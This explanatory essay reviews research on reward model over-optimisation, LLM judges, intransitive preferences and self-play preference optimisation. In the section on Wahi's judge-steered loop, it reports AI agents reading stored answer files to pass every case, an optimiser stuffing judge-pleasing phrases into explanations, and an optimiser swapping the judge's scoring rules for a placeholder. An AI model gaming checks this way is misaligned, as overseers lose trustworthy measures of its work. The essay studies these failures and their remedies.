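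The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). According to the summary in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the true reward first rose in proportion to √K as K grew, then levelled off or fell, as in the earlier calculation with 1% exploits. Later researchers found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation.

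In these experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human raters. It supplied the verdicts and also the "true" reward used to measure the final results. The curves therefore show what happens when someone optimises against a model that imitates another model. They don't measure any difference between the gold model and what people want.

We would expect the square root if rewards are normally distributed. For the best of 5, 20 and 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, √(2K) is 1.27, 2.02 and 2.69, all within 10% of the exact averages in the third section.

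### How much optimisation the data can support

A reward model fitted to more comparisons should be harder to over-optimise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues look for that rule, starting with a simplified model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. Someone chooses M pairs of answers to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can then raise the average reward by more than

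σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K holds because a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on rare, excellent answers. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so they can do no more than identify the best of those 2pM.

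The proof also gives a method that comes close to this limit. It takes about √(2M) answers (774 for 300,000 comparisons), compares every pair once, and picks the relevant answer with the highest win rate. For large M and K, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even if the verdicts are noisy. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

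The logarithm makes further improvement expensive. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

The theorem explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, so selecting harder on it does not lower the true reward on average. The gain can fall only if the proxy has errors that selection favors, such as when a neural network gives high scores to bad answers of a kind absent from its training data.

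Aouad and colleagues then tested the rule in an experiment similar to the one from 2022:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.
2. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters judged 300 pairs of answers per prompt, 300,000 pairs in all.
3. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these verdicts.
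4. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they applied best-of-n for many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward that any n achieved.

They also tried reweighting, which scales each answer's frequency in proportion to e^(βr) and approximates the result of training with a limit on K. The table shows how well four formulas fit the peak reward; an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Reward model and verdicts | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
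|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than growth with M or √M. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm is weaker. For the smallest model, log M fits about as well, and slightly better when the verdicts are noisy. In those noisy runs, 33.6% of the verdicts were reversed at random, and R² was between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% that the abstract gives. The assumption of a bell curve seems less important, because the gold rewards were visibly skewed for four prompts that the researchers examined.

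The rule describes the highest point of each curve, which the researchers found by looking at the gold reward. A developer who sees only the reward model's scores doesn't know when to stop, and may end up with much less gold reward. The experiment increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with actual training of the language model as future work.

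### Good agreement, bad choices

The judge in best-of-n can also be a language model, and developers often check such a judge by correlating its scores with trusted ratings. A small example with two questions shows how this check can mislead.

| | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy question, answer 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard question, answer 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
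| Hard question, answer 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse answer to each question. The correlation comes almost entirely from the judge recognising that answers to the easy question are better. This ability doesn't help best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same question.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. GPT-5 found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25%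 for a random pick. The reference ratings came from an earlier evaluation, and Landesberg notes that they too are only a proxy for true quality.

Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference ratings and 74% in the judge's scores. Ties made matters worse, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both candidates the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs it had to separate.

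Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Better judges made much better choices, so GPT-5's weak result doesn't reflect a fixed limit of the method. Every judge still looked better across all prompts than within individual prompts. Rescaling the scores to match the reference ratings raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but didn't improve the choices, because it doesn't move a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one.

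The pool also affects how good a judge appears. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the possible improvement achieved by its choices rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling similar answers apart. In practice, the n answers usually come from the same model and are therefore similar. In a pilot with answers from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

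Asking the judge to compare answers directly can recover information lost in its scores. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of these pairs included an unhelpful answer, which inflates both percentages. However, when Landesberg compared every pair among four answers and accounted for the amount of text processed, direct comparison did worse than scoring, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Four answers need six comparisons but only four scores. Direct comparison seems to help with two answers, but it is unclear whether it helps with more.

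### A loop steered by a judge

Landesberg's judges each made a single round of choices. Wahi describes a search that used a judge's scores repeatedly. One language model rewrote another's instructions, and the program tested the new version on a fixed set of cases and kept it if the pass rate had not fallen. Each step thus compared a new candidate with the current one, although the judge gave scores or pass/fail results rather than pairwise verdicts. The tasks were reviewing contracts and rating code quality. A related loop improved the judge's own instructions by comparing the judge's ratings with reference ratings.

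| What happened | What the measure showed | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found stored files containing the expected answers | 100% of 47 cases passed | The same agent passed 68.1% without access to the files |
| The optimiser added phrases that the judge liked to every explanation | Passes for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent found defects no more accurately |
| The optimiser replaced the judge's scoring rules with a placeholder | The judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The program gave every item a default score of 3 |
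| A faulty label marked a correct warning about tax clauses as a mistake | Agreement with the labels rose | The optimiser deleted the rules on tax clauses |

Only the added phrases exploited the judge's preferences. The other failures came from the files, the program around the judge, and the labels, so a perfect judge would not have prevented them.

Improving the judge was also difficult. Over five rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the scores for known defects and asked for step-by-step checks, but agreement with the reference ratings fell from 25 of 54 items to 23. Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 28. Wahi considers this evidence that changing the order of the output works better than changing the instructions. A gain of five items is weak support for that, particularly since a model produced the reference ratings for 39 of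 the 54 items.

### Circles among judges and in public rankings

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports intransitive verdicts in all four scenarios it examined with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They generally became more common as the compared models got closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was more intransitive in all four, possibly because it often couldn't tell which answer was better and relied on biases instead.

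*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that GPT-4o was less intransitive than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. One set of verdicts from GPT-4o had an intransitivity rate of 0.020, while a judge choosing at random would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all groups of three. Asking judges to reason step by step made their comparisons more accurate but also more intransitive, so a developer who selected judges for consistency alone could end up with a less accurate one.

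Rewording the request doesn't seem to help much. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried six versions with limited success. The paper proposes filtering intransitive verdicts out of the data used to train judges. This makes the remaining verdicts easier to fit with scores, but as with the buyer's bicycles, you can't tell from a circle which of its verdicts is wrong.

A circle does little damage if the candidates in it are almost equally good. The circles in these measurements are most common among similar models, which limits the harm they do. But a search that works well leaves only similar candidates in the pool, so circles may become more frequent as it progresses.

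*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by a rescaled Bradley-Terry score instead of their average win rates. This should correct for differences in opponents, since a model gets less credit for beating weak ones. The correction works only if a single score per model predicts all the results, which requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

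*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this rule on Chatbot Arena's votes. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that named a winner, while their results against the same other models imply 60.3%. With that many votes, chance would typically shift the observed figure by only about half a percentage point. Both figures favor the larger model, so this isn't a case of circular preferences. But if the scores don't fit every pair, a model's position can depend on which opponents it met most often, which the scores were meant to prevent. Reward models are based on the same formula but score single answers rather than whole models, and the paper only hypothesizes a similar misfit there.

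*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) argues that transitivity is unrealistic when several skills or strategies matter, and proposes a statistical model that can represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The statistical model predicts votes without assuming a single ranking, so a public leaderboard using it would need another rule to decide which language model goes first.

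### Rewarding the win rate directly

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the training method that Swamy and colleagues built on the minimax equilibrium, doesn't need a reward model. For a language model, it would work like this:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A judge compares the answer with recent answers from the same model, typically ten of them.
3. The answer's reward is its win rate in these comparisons, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.
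4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model, and the new answer replaces the oldest of the ten.

A reward model learns one fixed score for each answer, whereas in SPO an answer's reward changes as the model's other answers change. SPO can therefore handle circular preferences, where the answer that wins most often depends on which other answers are common.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot stand, not on language models. They compared it with a reward model they kept retraining on new comparisons.

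| Judge's preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Circular, from three groups of consistent raters choosing among three options | SPO came very close to the minimax equilibrium |
| Circular, over a robot's final position around a centre | The robot kept moving round in circles, which matched the equilibrium on average |
| Consistent with a real score | SPO learned as fast as the reward model, sometimes faster |
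| The same, with some verdicts reversed at random | SPO tolerated about 10 percentage points more reversals before doing as badly as the reward model |
| High score overall, but a low score in the last quarter of the attempt | SPO learned the change in behaviour and the reward model did not |

The guarantee for SPO applies to the average of all versions of the model, but the practical algorithm returns only the version that does best on validation data. If preferences are circular, that version may be far from the equilibrium.

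The last row of the table is weak evidence about language models, because the reward model in that test scored each moment separately and so couldn't express a rule about the whole attempt. A reward model for language reads the whole answer and doesn't have this limitation. Munos and colleagues (2023), whose work Swamy and colleagues describe as the closest to their own, applied a similar game to summarising documents. They also found that models trained to predict comparisons worked better on new cases than reward models trained on the same data.

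SPO addresses circular preferences and disagreement between raters, and it tolerates random errors fairly well, but it doesn't correct for a judge that prefers the wrong thing. If the judge favours longer answers, an answer earns a high reward by being longer than the model's last ten. As the model adapts, its answers must become even longer to earn the same reward. The average reward won't show this problem because of the Red Queen effect.

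### Which remedies help

The most common remedy is to limit K. A model needs a K of at least log 100 = 4.6 to produce only exploits if the original model produced them 1% of the time, so a limit below that rules this out. But harm can start at a much lower K. In the calculation with 1% exploits, the true value was highest with seven candidates (K = 1.1) and fell below that of a random pick with 26 (K = 2.3).

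The rule of Aouad and colleagues describes how the limit should grow with the number of comparisons, but where to set it depends on p, which nobody knows for a real set of prompts. A developer therefore has to find the peak by measuring true value on at least a sample of answers. This held-back measure becomes less informative each time the developer uses it to adjust the limit.

A limit on K also does little to protect a minority of raters. If the original model gives short and long answers equally often, switching entirely to short ones produces a K of only log 2, or about 0.7. Keeping the share of short answers at or below 72% would require a limit of about 0.1 on that prompt, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

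An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and penalises disagreement between them, for instance by taking the lowest score. If any one model has a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, and the errors are independent, all five models in an ensemble will overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. But models trained on the same verdicts inherit the same faults from the judge, and five models that all learned to favour long answers are no better than one. The published evidence fits this. Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles among the methods that reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in one of the studies they cite, state in the title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

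Collecting new comparisons during training addresses a different weakness, which is that the model, as it changes, writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Comparisons of these new answers can correct the reward model's scores. Swamy and colleagues suggest that frequent updates might lead a reward model to the minimax equilibrium on average. In their experiments, however, the reward model received new comparisons throughout and still did no better than SPO. New comparisons from the same judge also repeat that judge's mistakes. How much they help with language models remains open, as Aouad and colleagues chose all their pairs in advance and leave adaptive collection to future work.

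Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and apply preferences only when choosing an answer, as in best-of-n. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues from an economic model that training on human feedback can amplify errors in the reward and makes a system less flexible when goals vary. With best-of-n, someone who finds a fault in the judge can replace the judge and choose again, because the fault was never trained into the model. But best-of-n multiplies the computation needed for every answer, and it is just as easy to over-optimize.

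Wahi's remedy is to give the final decision to checks that the judge can't overrule. Agents work without access to stored answers, the model that proposes a change can't apply it, and simple programs reject changes that break fixed rules. If a change lowers the pass rate, the system undoes it. The tests also include cases that are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Wahi got this idea from a badly written case that only the agents with access to the stored answers had passed.

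In about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. A language-model reviewer had approved six of the 13 that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This shows that the reviewer's approval was not enough, but some of the pass rates also came from a language-model judge, so the checks were only partly independent. Without a comparison run that omitted the checks, it is hard to say how much they improved the final agents.

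The best evidence of real improvement comes from Wahi's largest test set, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 on the 19 held back. Wahi thinks the similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and repeating a test often changed the result by one case.

The optimiser can also end up optimising against the checks. After a rejection, it sees the reasons and can revise its proposal up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that a proposal accepted on the third attempt may be a better change or may only suit the reviewer better.
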